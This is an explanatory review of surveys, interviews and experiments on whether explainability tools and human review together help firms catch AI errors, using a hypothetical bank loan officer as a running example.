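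The remaining 45% of use cases involve no automated decision-making, so a person presumably makes the decision with some help from AI. A loan officer who accepts every recommendation would fall into this group, as would one who checks each recommendation against the bank statements, because the survey records only who formally decides.

In the 2026 survey, 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire had deployed AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out several steps towards a goal. Most of these agents support decisions that people make and execute, and only 2% of firms (about two) reported agents with broad autonomy. This figure is not comparable with the 2% from 2024, which was a share of use cases. According to Lewis Silkin, fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments.

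The UK firms were also more likely to control data risks before deployment than to monitor and review systems afterwards. The panel's organisers recommended comparing how often reviewers reject outputs in practice with how often they did so in testing, which a firm cannot do if it doesn't monitor the system after launch.

The consultancy McKinsey has come closest to asking how much AI output people check. For its March 2025 report on the state of AI, it surveyed 1,491 people in July 2024. Among respondents whose organisations use generative AI, 27% said that people review all of its output before use, and a similar share said that people check a fifth of it or less. The rest, a little under half, gave an answer in between or did not know.

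Suppose a bank's staff check a random fifth of its AI outputs and stop 40% of the errors in them, as the loan officer did without explanations in the invented figures. They would stop 8% of all errors. To stop 40% of all errors at that rate without checking more outputs, they would have to choose a fifth that contained every error. Better explanations could help only with the outputs they check.

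Still, a firm that reviews everything is not necessarily safer. Staff who skim thousands of marketing drafts may catch fewer important problems than staff who check only the riskiest fifth of their firm's output. Respondents also had to estimate the share reviewed across their whole organisation, which few of them can have observed. An executive may know the policy and assume that staff follow it.

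*The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025), McKinsey's next report, covers 1,993 respondents in 105 countries, surveyed between 25 June and 29 July 2025. McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of world economic output. It asked whether an organisation has "defined processes to determine how and when model outputs need human validation". A firm could have such processes and still decide that very little needs reviewing.

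Respondents at what McKinsey calls AI high performers were more likely than others to report having processes for human validation, and this was among the survey items that best distinguished the two groups. High performers are the roughly 6% of respondents (109 people) who attribute at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit to AI and say it has brought significant value. Bryce Hall, a McKinsey associate partner who worked on the report, draws on this result and McKinsey's client work to argue that companies capture value when experienced staff step in at the right points.

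The survey cannot show whether that is true. Profitable users of AI may have more money for formal processes. The same person also reported both the profits and the process, and someone enthusiastic about their firm's AI may rate both generously. The survey also measures profit, and a review process could increase profit without catching more of the errors that harm people like the electrician.

High performers also reported more negative consequences from AI, particularly involving intellectual property and legal compliance. Singla and colleagues think this is because high performers use AI more ambitiously, with twice as many use cases as others. Another possible reason is that firms that check more outputs find more errors, so a firm that reports few problems may not be looking for them.

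*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) draws on 1,719 respondents who answered between 4 May and 8 June 2026. High performers were again more likely to report the human-review practice. But McKinsey had changed the statement to "We have determined how and when model outputs need a human in the loop", and a firm can determine this without defining a process for it. A rise between the two years could therefore come from the softer wording.

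Tinkoff and colleagues also asked people about their own use of AI at work. Of the 1,490 respondents broken down by role, 1,078 (72%) were top executives or senior managers. Half of all respondents said AI helps them make better decisions, compared with 60% of managers in the OECD survey. Among middle managers and individual staff, 47% reported at least one negative effect, compared with 31% of their seniors. The negative effects they could choose from included feeling overwhelmed by the volume of AI output and becoming worse at thinking critically, both of which would make someone a worse reviewer. The people who check outputs are probably more often in this junior group, so a survey answered mostly by executives may make review look healthier than it is.

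In the OECD survey, nearly 90% of managers said their firm has at least one measure to govern its management software. The options were impact or risk assessments, regular audits, guidelines, an ethics officer or board, a complaints channel, and consultation of workers, but not human review of individual decisions or explanations. Guidelines were the most common measure, in place at 46% to 91% of firms depending on the country. Some may well include instructions for managers to check the software's recommendations, but the survey did not cover what the guidelines say. The OECD calls for more research into whether the measures work.

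The same applies to the executive survey that MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG ran alongside the panel in 2025. Of its 1,221 respondents, 85% said their organisation has a responsible AI programme, and 25% said it has a mature one. Such a programme could include strong review and good explanations, or it could consist of a policy document and a committee. The gap between the two figures suggests that many executives don't think having a programme is enough.

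### Do firms act on the risks they name?

In a 2024 survey cited in McKinsey's *Building AI trust*, 40% of respondents identified explainability as a key risk in adopting generative AI, but only 17% said they were working to mitigate it. If both figures are shares of the same respondents, more than half of those who identified the risk were not working to mitigate it.

A firm that uses a chatbot to draft internal emails may agree that nobody can explain the chatbot's wording and reasonably decide not to spend money on the problem. The survey questions covered generative AI in general, so the results cannot distinguish this firm from a bank that lets a language model summarise loan files without knowing how the model selects what to leave out.

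A year later, Singla and colleagues asked about harm that had already occurred. They found that 51% of respondents whose organisations use AI had seen at least one negative consequence in the past year, and nearly a third of all respondents reported consequences from inaccuracy. Explainability was the second most commonly reported cause, yet it was not among the risks that organisations most often worked to mitigate. Respondents were otherwise more likely to report work on risks that had already hurt their organisation. However, the share mitigating explainability risks had grown since 2022.

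Part of the reason may be that firms can address inaccuracy by having someone check the output, while it is much less obvious what they should do when they can't explain a language model's answer. Some firms may also be relying on the same checks for both problems. That would mean using human review as a replacement for explanations, which the panel's majority rejected. The survey did not collect firms' reasons.

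McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) surveyed about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents were directly responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk or investment, so they should know more about controls than a general sample of executives. They too reported that work on risks lags behind awareness in nearly every category. McKinsey used respondents' own descriptions to score their organisations' responsible AI practices on a four-level scale, and the average rose from 2.0 in 2025 to 2.3. Nearly 60% of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training as the main barrier. McKinsey's article gives no separate result for explainability.

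In the trust survey, about 8% of organisations reported an AI-related incident, a share that McKinsey describes as steady since 2025. This is unlikely to be consistent with the 51% above unless respondents understand "incident" and "negative consequence" very differently. "Negative consequence" can cover a wrong answer that annoyed a customer, whereas "incident" sounds like something a firm would log and report. The respondents also differ, but the wording probably explains much of the gap. Respondents can read "explainability method" and "human validation" broadly or narrowly too, so the same caution applies to those terms.

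The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance offers the most direct comparison of worries about explainability and human oversight. Among financial firms, 55% (187 of 342) picked "loss of human oversight and collective forgetting" as a leading risk, and 37% picked model opacity and lack of explainability. Regulators picked opacity more often than lost oversight, by 56% to 42%. The oversight item also covers the worry that staff will forget how to do the work themselves, so some firms may have picked it for that reason.

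The percentages are harder to compare because respondents chose from two separate lists, with opacity among 8 technical risks and lost oversight among 13 financial ones. Judging by the published shares, firms picked the average technical risk 45% of the time and the average financial risk 30% of the time. Opacity, at 37%, was therefore below the average for its list, while lost oversight, at 55%, was far above the average for its list. The contrast among firms is, if anything, stronger than the two percentages suggest.

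Firms and regulators may disagree because they need different things. The centre suggests that regulators need explanations to judge compliance and hold firms accountable, while firms care less about tracing a model's logic as long as its outputs are accurate and reliable. For example, a bank worries that its officers will no longer catch bad credit decisions or know how to make credit decisions without the system. Its regulator sees a decision months later and wants the reason for it. Both could say they want explainability and oversight, and still disagree about which to pay for first.

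### The surveys side by side

A dash means that the survey, or the published account of it, gives no figure on the point.

| Survey | Who answered | Explainability | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, 2024 | 118 UK financial firms | 81% of firms using AI employ a method. 34% of firms using or planning to use AI claim complete understanding | 24% of use cases with automated decisions involve people in critical or ambiguous ones (base unclear). 2% of use cases are fully autonomous |
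| Bank of England, 2026 | 196 UK financial firms, 105 in full | – | 2% of the 105 have agents with broad autonomy |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, October 2025 to January 2026 | 352 financial firms worldwide, plus vendors and regulators | 50% of 340 firms use a method | 55% of 342 firms name loss of oversight as a leading risk |
| OECD, published 2025 | Over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries | 27% of managers using the tools cannot follow their logic (not all tools are AI) | Not among the governance measures listed |
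| McKinsey, 2024 | Respondents to its 2024 survey on the state of AI | 40% name it as a generative AI risk, 17% are mitigating it | – |
| McKinsey's March 2025 report, survey of July 2024 | 1,491 people, mixed roles | – | 27% of those at organisations using generative AI say people review all its output. A similar share say a fifth or less |
| Singla and colleagues, June to July 2025 | 1,993 people, mixed roles | Second most reported source of negative consequences, not among the most mitigated | High performers more often have processes for deciding when people validate outputs |
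| MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG, 2025 | 1,221 executives | – | – (85% have a responsible AI programme, 25% a mature one) |
| McKinsey, December 2025 to January 2026 | About 500 organisations, AI governance and risk staff | – | – (average maturity of responsible AI 2.3 out of 4) |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, May to June 2026 | 1,719 people, mostly senior | One of the risks respondents could say they mitigate | High performers more often have determined when outputs need a person |

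## Do firms with explainability tools oversee AI better?

The survey figures so far don't show whether firms with explainability tools oversee AI better, because the surveys count firms with these tools and firms with human review separately. To find out, researchers would need to measure both in the same firms, along with an outcome such as the share of the AI's errors that reviewers catch. Researchers have sometimes asked the same people about both, but the outcomes they measured are mostly opinions.

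The Bank of England's 2024 totals don't show whether firms with explainability methods understand their AI better, because they count methods and understanding separately. Of the roughly 100 firms that used AI or planned to, about 72 had an explainability method and about 28 did not. About 46 of the 100 reported only a partial understanding of their AI. If those 46 included all 28 firms without a method, they would include only 18 (25%) of the 72 with one, and the methods would look very useful. But the published totals would also fit if all 46 firms had a method. Partial understanding would then affect 64% of the firms with a method and none of those without, and the methods would look harmful.

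A table that crossed the two answers would show which case is closer to the truth, but not why. The largest banks have more staff to check AI outputs and probably more explainability tools, so tools and careful review could occur together even if neither improved the other. Understanding is also a poor measure of oversight, because a bank's engineers may understand a credit model that its loan officers never question.

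Some safeguards are also so common that too few firms lack them to make a comparison. Lewis Silkin reports that 94% of respondents to the 2026 UK survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards. If that is a share of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, only about six had none.

The same survey suggests that comparing AI systems within a firm would be better than comparing firms. 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for AI they had built, but only 24% did so for AI they had bought. For example, a bank could compare how often its officers catch errors in a credit model that its engineers understand and in one that it bought. The comparison would be imperfect, because bought systems often do different jobs from those built in-house. Lewis Silkin says that firms widely reported human approval, but doesn't break this down by who built the system.

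Firms may also confuse explainability with human oversight when they answer surveys. The AI Consortium is a forum where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority discuss AI with the industry. According to its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members working on generative AI listed a human in the loop among the features that can address explainability and transparency. A firm that thinks this way might say it has explainability because a person checks the outputs. A survey would then find that the two controls go together partly because some firms had counted human review as both.

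### The survey that comes closest

Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024), from Stanford University and the consultancy Accenture, surveyed senior executives at 1,000 organisations with annual revenue of at least $500 million for *Responsible AI in the Global Context*. The survey, conducted in February and March 2024, asked the same firms about explainability and several kinds of support for oversight.

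The executives rated how far their organisation had put various safeguards in place, from "not applied" to "fully operationalized". These included training users in a model's limits, designing interfaces that people understand, logging outputs, and using explainability tools such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most influenced the output. A separate question covered monitoring after launch. No question covered whether anyone checks or overrides individual outputs, as a loan officer would.

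Reuel and colleagues did not report whether organisations with explainability tools were more likely to have the other safeguards. They scored each organisation by averaging across the safeguards, counting a fully operational safeguard as 100 and anything less as 0. The mean score was about 35. An organisation with explainability tools but no user training could get the same score as one with training but no tools, so the scores cannot be used to test whether the safeguards complement each other.

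Their regressions relate the scores to the risks that executives named and the regulation they expected. Organisations whose executives named human interaction risks, a category that includes over-reliance on AI, scored about 3.5 points lower than others. The scoring method could explain at least part of this gap. The researchers asked about safeguards only for the risks that an executive had named, and the safeguards for human interaction were the least developed of all, so naming that risk added low scores to the organisation's average. The gap therefore does not by itself show that firms worry about over-reliance and do little about it.

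The same rule limits what anyone could learn from the raw answers. Only 35% of executives named human interaction risks, so at most 350 organisations answered the questions on user training and interface design. Of these, only those that also named transparency risks rated their explainability tools. A cross-tabulation of the organisations that answered both sets of questions would still be worth publishing, although the questionnaire did not cover errors caught.

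In the survey, about 9% of organisations reached the top level for their governance plans and processes, but only 0.8% reached it for safeguards in operation, and none reached both. Reuel and colleagues worry that organisations may look better prepared than they are. Measuring oversight by asking about policies may therefore overstate it.

### Questionnaires about trust

Academic researchers have often surveyed the same people about explainability and a second topic, usually trust. Many use a structural equation model. Respondents rate several statements about each concept, such as one on how clear the AI's reasons are, and the researchers treat the ratings as imperfect measures of an underlying attitude. They then estimate how strongly one attitude predicts another. *Explainability, Safety Cues, and Trust in GenAI Advisors* (2025) applies this method to trust in generative AI assistants.

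When the same person rates how understandable and how trustworthy an AI system is, as in McKinsey's survey of high performers, they may rate it highly on both because they like it, even if the explanations had no effect.

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies from a search covering 2017 to 2024, focusing on non-generative AI. Sixty of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, and the other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation. The average correlation between explainability and trust was about 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.17 to 0.22 in a model that let the true correlation differ between studies. Atf and Lewis call this moderate, but that overstates it, because differences in explainability account for about 4% of the differences in trust (0.20 squared).

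Even a strong correlation between explainability tools and trust would not mean better oversight, because a loan officer who trusts the system more may overrule it less, whether it is right or wrong. An average trust rating does not measure whether she trusts the right recommendations.

Participants in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) decided on 15 loan applications with each AI system and then rated their trust in it. The average rating was 2.98 without explanations, 3.51 with basic ones and 4.22 with interactive ones. The difference between no explanations and interactive ones is about 1.8 standard deviations. Atf and Lewis's correlation corresponds to a difference of only about 0.4 standard deviations, if half the people had explanations. The effect may be larger in the loan study partly because participants also filled in a questionnaire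 about explainability, so many could probably guess what the researchers were interested in.

A more useful result from the loan study is that the presence of an explanation affected novices' trust most, while experts' trust better matched the quality of each system. An inexperienced loan officer might therefore trust a system more just because it gives a reason. This result concerns only reported trust, but the study also logged every decision, a kind of behaviour that trust ratings leave out.

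Perceived control is closer to oversight than trust is, but it is also an opinion. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports regressions on how people feel about AI in tax administration. Problems with assessing the AI were associated with a sense of lost control that was 1.50 points higher, compared with 1.50 points for dependence on the AI and 1.44 for problems with contesting its decisions. So explainability had no special link with feeling in control, at least in this case. The results concern public attitudes to government, and reviewers in firms may feel differently because they can act on a case themselves. A loan officer who can overrule a refusal could feel fully in control and still not notice that the debt figure is out of date.

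Drzyzga (2026), in *Human and Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed people online about 12 aspects of explainability and controllability. Respondents generally considered both topics important, though their opinions often varied widely. Like the panel's vote, the survey measured what people want.

### What people inside firms describe

Interviews and case studies can show how an explanation gets used, but not how common a practice is. In *Building an Artificial Intelligence Explanation Capability*, Someh, Beath and Zutavern argue that companies need an "AI explanation capability" before their AI initiatives can thrive. The work comes from the MIT Center for Information Systems Research (MIT CISR), whose consortium includes around 70 organisations. The capability's four dimensions are decision tracing, bias remediation, boundary setting and value formulation. Together they are meant to address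 AI that is unproven, opaque, mindless or prone to drift.

Judging by the names, decision tracing is closest to explainability. Boundary setting presumably means limiting what the AI may do, which is closer to oversight. A firm with the full capability therefore has some of both, so comparing it with a firm that has neither would not separate the effect of explanations from the effect of oversight. Whether a firm "thrives" is also a different outcome from how many errors it catches, as profit was in McKinsey's surveys.

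McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK for about an hour each. The researchers recruited them through their own networks, and most worked in technical jobs such as data analytics and cyber security. One participant said that proper oversight is possible only when people understand the input, the output and the steps in between. SHAP scores would not meet this demanding standard, since they show none of the steps.

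Thirteen of the 15 participants said that humans need to be able to understand a model's decisions, and the same 13 named explainability as a key challenge. McCormack and colleagues list which participants raised each theme, so a reader can cross-tabulate the themes, which the large surveys do not do. Of those 13, seven also said that humans should check AI at certain points, as did one of the other two. These numbers are far too small to show a relationship, and someone who didn't bring up human checks may still favour them. The interviews do show that a person can hold either view without raising the other.

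Eight participants thought that AI systems don't have enough humans in the loop, and some worried about the people who already review them. One said that reviewers should have no incentive to choose profit, and doubted that a shareholder could decide fairly between profit and ethics. If the loan officer's bonus depends on keeping losses low, an explanation that mentions high debt gives her an acceptable reason to reject a loan she already had a financial incentive to reject.

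### Who receives the explanations?

The complementarity argument assumes that explanations reach the person who reviews the output. In McCormack and colleagues' interviews, the explanations often went to someone else. One participant described using SHAP and LIME, another method for explaining single predictions, to explain models to management and build trust in the models. Two said that transparency helped senior leaders trust AI systems more and accept the results quickly, which does not suggest closer scrutiny.

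Another participant's firm could explain its models internally but did not share the explanations with its platform's users. A survey would still count the firm as having an explainability method.

A different participant gave the best example of explanations leading to more oversight, saying that when an AI provider is open with a client, the client can ask for changes to the model and for extra points at which a person steps in. If the electrician's bank learned that its supplier's model gives great weight to recorded debts, it could insist that an officer confirm the balance before any refusal. This would help the electrician even if the officer never saw an explanation of his case. A researcher who only compared officers with and without explanations on their screens would miss this effect.

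For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops, each with three people from computer science or psychology. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers using a sample solution, which allowed about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about working out the system's strengths and weaknesses to find undeserved points, or about concentrating on borderline grades.

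Faas and colleagues asked what would help and found four needs: insight into the AI's capabilities and decision process, a clear role, a meaningful contribution to the work, and contact with fellow reviewers and with the AI. Insight into capabilities isn't quite the same as an explanation of a single output. If a reviewer knew that the system graded long answers generously, she would know which ones to read, while a reason attached to each of the 82 grades would give her 82 explanations to read as well. The workshops collected design ideas, so they don't show whether meeting any of these needs would have led to more corrections.

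In software firms, the reviewers and the developers are often the same people. For *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five software practitioners and surveyed 50 graduates of their institution's computer science programme, most of them senior engineers or technical leads. One interviewee said that reviewing code from a single AI run takes three to four times as long as generating it. Another described code that was "functionally correct, but nobody understands why". A third could no longer change parts of a system because he couldn't trace why they were there.

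These engineers lack an explanation of the code, and a full account of the language model that wrote it might not help them. One interviewee wanted engineers to be able to diagnose and reconstruct what a system does when they need to, using logs and visualisations, without having read every line. Stolze and Strässle call this "operational explainability". How much engineers need to understand depends on the stakes. They may not need to understand individual lines of a throwaway prototype, but they should understand every statement in a database migration.

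In the survey, 23 of the 50 respondents wanted support with standards for reviewing AI-generated code, and 15 wanted support with monitoring and traceability tools. These totals don't show how many wanted both. The respondents were volunteers from one alumni network, and Stolze and Strässle treat their answers only as context for the interviews.

Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, draws on case studies of predictive maintenance, which uses AI to forecast when machines will fail. He describes specialists who interpret the AI's output together, adapt their workflows and refine the rules. In such a firm, people use explanations as a group, and the explanations are useful partly because a colleague may know something the reviewer doesn't. Herrmann also notes that management's rules take effect only to the extent that they become part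 of everyday practice. This is another reason we can't infer much about how staff use an explainability tool from the fact that their firm owns one.

Some firms are moving away from both controls as the surveys describe them. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) covers three meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025. Several participants said that the traditional emphasis on how a model maps inputs to outputs wasn't tenable or fully effective for increasingly complex AI. Participants also thought AI agents challenge the idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what whole systems can do. A firm that took this approach might drop its SHAP scores and review fewer individual cases, yet supervise its AI more closely than before. A survey of the two controls would record that firm as having weakened both.

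### How keeping records changes oversight

Firms could get better evidence by logging what reviewers see and do, but staff may respond to the logging itself. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, surveyed 100 professionals from 21 countries who work with or manage algorithmic systems, which include AI. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online research platform, and most had five years' experience or less.

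Of the 100, 87 said that their organisation automatically records information about its system. The most common purpose was monitoring or improving performance, at 74%, and 65% said the records help to verify that the system works correctly or to find faults. Fifty-eight respondents said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them thought the changes were positive. For example, one said that employees took more care when recording orders and customer details.

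However, 23 respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. Some of this was ordinary reluctance, and one respondent blamed weak technical skills. Another had seen people change large amounts of information to match their performance targets, then change it back after the audit. Chappidi and colleagues warn that staff may appear to comply while undermining the purpose of the records. These are also self-reports, but respondents are less likely to exaggerate conduct that reflects badly on their own organisations.

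The same could happen to a measure of errors caught. If the bank judged its officers by how many refusals they overrule, some might overrule sound refusals to reach the expected number. Oversight would then look more active in the log, but the bank would be making more bad loans.

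## Do explanations help reviewers catch the AI's errors?

In an experiment, researchers can know which AI outputs are wrong and record how each reviewer handles them. None of the surveys did this. Most experimenters report accuracy, the share of reviewers' final decisions that are right, but accuracy can rise while reviewers catch fewer errors.

Suppose the bank's AI system is right in 90 of 100 loan cases. Without explanations, the loan officer corrects 4 of the 10 errors but wrongly overrides 5 of the 90 right recommendations, so 89 final decisions are right. With explanations, she corrects 3 errors and wrongly overrides 1 right recommendation, so 92 are right.

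| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors corrected, out of 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Right recommendations wrongly overridden, out of 90 | 5 | 1 |
| Right final decisions, out of 100 | 89 | 92 |

With explanations, the officer stops 30% of the AI's errors instead of 40%. Her overrides do become more accurate, since three of four are now justified, compared with four of nine before. An experimenter who reported only the bottom row would therefore conclude that explanations had improved the review.

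With explanations, the bank misses one more AI error but wrongly overrides four fewer correct recommendations. That is better overall unless an uncorrected error does more than four times as much harm as a wrong override. The two kinds of mistake may also harm different people. Applicants like the electrician suffer if the AI's errors are mostly wrong refusals, while the bank loses money if the officer's wrong overrides are mostly loans that nobody repays.

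More generally, let a be the share of the AI's outputs that are right, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of its right outputs that she wrongly overrides. Then

accuracy = a + (1 − a)c − aw

If a, the AI's accuracy, is 0.9, raising w (the share of right answers the reviewer overturns) by one percentage point lowers final accuracy by 0.9 points, while raising c (the share of wrong answers the reviewer corrects) by one point adds only 0.1. Final accuracy then depends mostly on how often the reviewer leaves right answers alone. An officer who approved all 100 recommendations unread would score 90 and beat the officer who reviewed them without explanations. Anything that makes people agree more with an accurate system therefore tends to raise accuracy, even if they have stopped reviewing.

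### The MIT Solve experiment

The experiment closest to ordinary office review took place at MIT Solve, which runs yearly challenges for social ventures with up to $1 million in funding. In the first round of judging, screeners decide only whether a submission meets a minimum standard and should go forward. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues had 228 people (72 experts and 156 community screeners) screen 48 real submissions to Solve's 2024 challenge on global health equity. The experts were people affiliated with Solve as employees, sponsors or reviewers, and did not necessarily know much about health.

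Screeners worked without AI, with a black-box recommendation from OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to pass or fail the submission, or with a recommendation and a narrative explanation. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of these three conditions and randomly picked the submissions, so they could attribute differences in behaviour to the kind of help people received. The screeners made 3,002 decisions, about 13 per person and 63 per submission.

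The newest version of the paper dates from 2026, and TECHNIS, a research group on innovation, posted its abstract for a November webinar by Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers. Black-box recommendations improved the screeners' decisions, as judged against an independent expert benchmark. Narrative explanations did not, although people complied with them more. The screeners were especially ready to follow a narrative that recommended rejection, which substantially increased false negatives. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes these as ideas that evaluators rejected but the expert panel thought should have advanced.

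The researchers also found that narratives suppressed what they call productive overrides, in which a person catches an AI error by rejecting a wrong recommendation. The narratives did this by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". Screeners who got explanations did less checking, whereas several members of the MIT Sloan Management Review panel had predicted that review without explanations would become rubber-stamping. In the notation of the bank example, c(1,1) was lower than c(0,1), so the two safeguards interfered with each other.

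In the first version of the paper, screeners with either kind of AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a submission than screeners without it. When GPT-4 recommended failing a submission on subjective criteria, which call for personal judgement, screeners followed the recommendation 12 points more often if it came with a narrative. The narrative made no significant difference when GPT-4 recommended passing a submission or failing it on objective criteria, which concern measurable facts.

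Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology firm's blog post about the newest version, reports that screeners agreed with the AI in 54% of cases when they could not see its recommendation and in roughly 75% under both AI conditions. These figures are second-hand, but they are consistent with the other results. If overall agreement was about the same under both AI conditions, narratives must have changed a limited set of decisions, as the result on subjective rejections suggests. The 54% figure also means that GPT-4 and the screeners often judged the same submissions differently, since two people who each passed half the submissions at random would agree 50% of the time.

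The researchers call the increase in false negatives substantial, but neither the abstract nor the press accounts give a figure. Okoone adds that narratives reduced false positives, meaning submissions that screeners passed but the panel would have rejected. The rise in one kind of error and the fall in the other would explain why narratives did not improve overall quality. A firm that screens for fraud might welcome this extra caution. At Solve, it led screeners to turn away promising ideas, and at a bank it would lead reviewers to uphold wrong refusals like the electrician's.

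The expert benchmark is a weak point. According to Okoone, it consisted of four human experts, and nobody knows whether the ideas they favoured would have worked. Four experts are probably a better guide than one screener, but they could all prefer conventional proposals. The experiment also used only 48 submissions. If GPT-4 and the panel disagreed about a dozen of them, all the evidence about catching errors comes from those dozen, however many people screened each one.

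One result from the first version favours explanations. Screeners whose mouse clicks showed more engagement with GPT-4's recommendations to fail a submission on objective grounds overrode them more often, particularly when they had a narrative. A narrative may give a careful reader something to check on factual criteria. But the researchers could not randomly assign people to click more, and they note that some screeners may have been looking for reasons to support a decision they already favoured.

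The experiment tested only one kind of explanation, a rationale written by GPT-4. The model generated both its recommendation and its rationale by predicting text, so, as Lane and colleagues stress, the rationale gave no real insight into how the model worked. SHAP scores at least reflect a model's calculation, but the experiment did not test whether they would have had the same effect.

### How the headline changed

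The findings from this one experiment have changed over three years. In 2024 the emphasis was on influence. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, a conference version, Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues reported that AI rationales significantly influenced subjective assessments by people at every level of expertise, and concluded that human oversight remained crucial for such assessments. *The Future of Decision-Making*, a summary for managers from Harvard Business School AI Institute, went further, saying that the narrative approach "stood out as particularly effective". Its evidence was that screeners followed the narratives more often, which shows only that the narratives were persuasive. It also warned that people might accept them uncritically.

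Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* that explanations meant to strengthen judgement increase reliance on the AI. Screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, which is close to Okoone's 21-point gap if the researchers meant percentage points. Screeners followed a narrative more when it was more persuasive and more consistent across criteria. They did better with either form of AI than without it, but narratives brought no improvement over black-box recommendations. The researchers also saw signs that narratives may lead screeners to reject more unconventional ideas with high potential.

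By 2026, the study reported that only the black-box recommendations improved decisions. The screeners had done nothing new, so the change from the first version must come from the analysis or the standard used to judge quality. The first version distinguished creative evaluation from tasks with a correct answer. When there is no correct answer, more compliance with the AI could look like an advantage, but it looked like a loss when measured against an expert panel.

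All the versions report that narratives made people follow GPT-4 more in subjective judgements. The 2025 and 2026 versions also report that narratives did not produce better decisions than black-box recommendations. These findings are therefore more secure than the newest claim, that screeners with narratives did no better than screeners with no AI.

The 2024 and 2026 versions have nearly the same title, so it is easy to quote the older headline finding by mistake. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), a review of AI's role in product innovation, cites the 2026 version under the 2024 version's Harvard working paper number.

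### Narratives written to persuade

The Solve results raise the question of whether a plainer narrative would have done better. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied how persuasive the explanations were on tasks with known answers. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient result afterwards.

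The experiment had 320 participants, recruited online and paid $5 each. Half predicted whether secondary school students had passed a course, and the other half predicted whether people in an old US census earned more than a certain amount. After some practice, each participant made 20 decisions. For each one they saw a short table of facts and a prediction from OpenAI's model GPT-4o, which was right about 67–69% of the time on the students and 72–76% on the census. A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw a neutral explanation, a mildly persuasive one or an extremely persuasive one. The text appeared word by word to encourage people to read it, and after each decision they learned whether they had been right.

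The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to lower accuracy and make people follow the AI more. Accuracy did not change significantly. People followed the AI more when they got a neutral explanation than when they saw only its prediction. Mildly persuasive explanations had a similar effect that was not quite significant, and the effect tapered off with extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because people didn't find the exaggerated language convincing. Since a neutral explanation was enough to increase reliance, a bank could not avoid the problem just by telling its language model to be neutral.

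Analyzing right and wrong predictions separately is more relevant to oversight. When there are only two possible answers, a person who doesn't follow a wrong prediction has corrected it, so reliance on wrong predictions measures missed errors. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong, which shows some ability to tell the two apart. With explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and sometimes more.

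Explanations can lead a reviewer to follow the AI more often, whether it is right or wrong, without changing her overall accuracy. In a hypothetical example, the AI is right in 70 of 100 cases. Without explanations, the reviewer follows 56 of the 70 right predictions and 18 of the 30 wrong ones, so she corrects 12 errors and gets 68 cases right. With explanations, she follows 60 right predictions and 22 wrong ones, so she corrects only 8 errors but still gets 68 cases right. A study that measured only accuracy would miss that she corrected a third fewer errors.

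Marusich and colleagues did not register this analysis or their comparison of people with the AI in advance, so both are weaker evidence than their result on accuracy. Among the 160 participants who saw only the prediction or a neutral explanation, 49 were more accurate than the AI, compared with 37 of the 160 who saw persuasive explanations. The difference could easily be due to chance. Participants also took longer with extremely persuasive explanations, even though timing started only after the whole text had appeared.

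The participants had no special knowledge of the students or the census, and they could consult only the table that the AI also had. A loan officer with bank statements might do better. But unlike the participants, she would not learn after each file whether she had been right, and she might never find out.

### When the reviewer knows something the AI does not

The loan officer could catch the AI's error about the electrician only because she had bank statements that the AI lacked. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) tests a similar situation in hiring. Participants studied 10 past hiring decisions and then predicted whether new candidates should be hired. Some participants had relevant knowledge that the AI lacked. The researchers designed the task so that the AI would be more accurate than people without this knowledge but less accurate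 than people with it. Participants with this knowledge therefore had good reason to rely on it when the AI disagreed.

Each participant decided once alone and again after seeing the AI's recommendation, and earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision. Because they had already formed a view, they could not use the AI to avoid thinking about the case. Seeing the AI's reasoning made people trust it more and rely less on what only they knew.

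This counts against the argument that explanations help because the reviewer can compare them with her own information. The earlier calculation of how often an explanation leads the loan officer to correct an error assumed that reading it didn't affect the later steps. If reading a fluent reason made her less likely to use the statements, and cut her chance of noticing the flaw from 70% to 50%, the share of errors corrected would fall from about 30% to about 22%. But the hiring task was synthetic, and an officer holding a document that plainly contradicts the AI might find it harder to ignore than a participant would.

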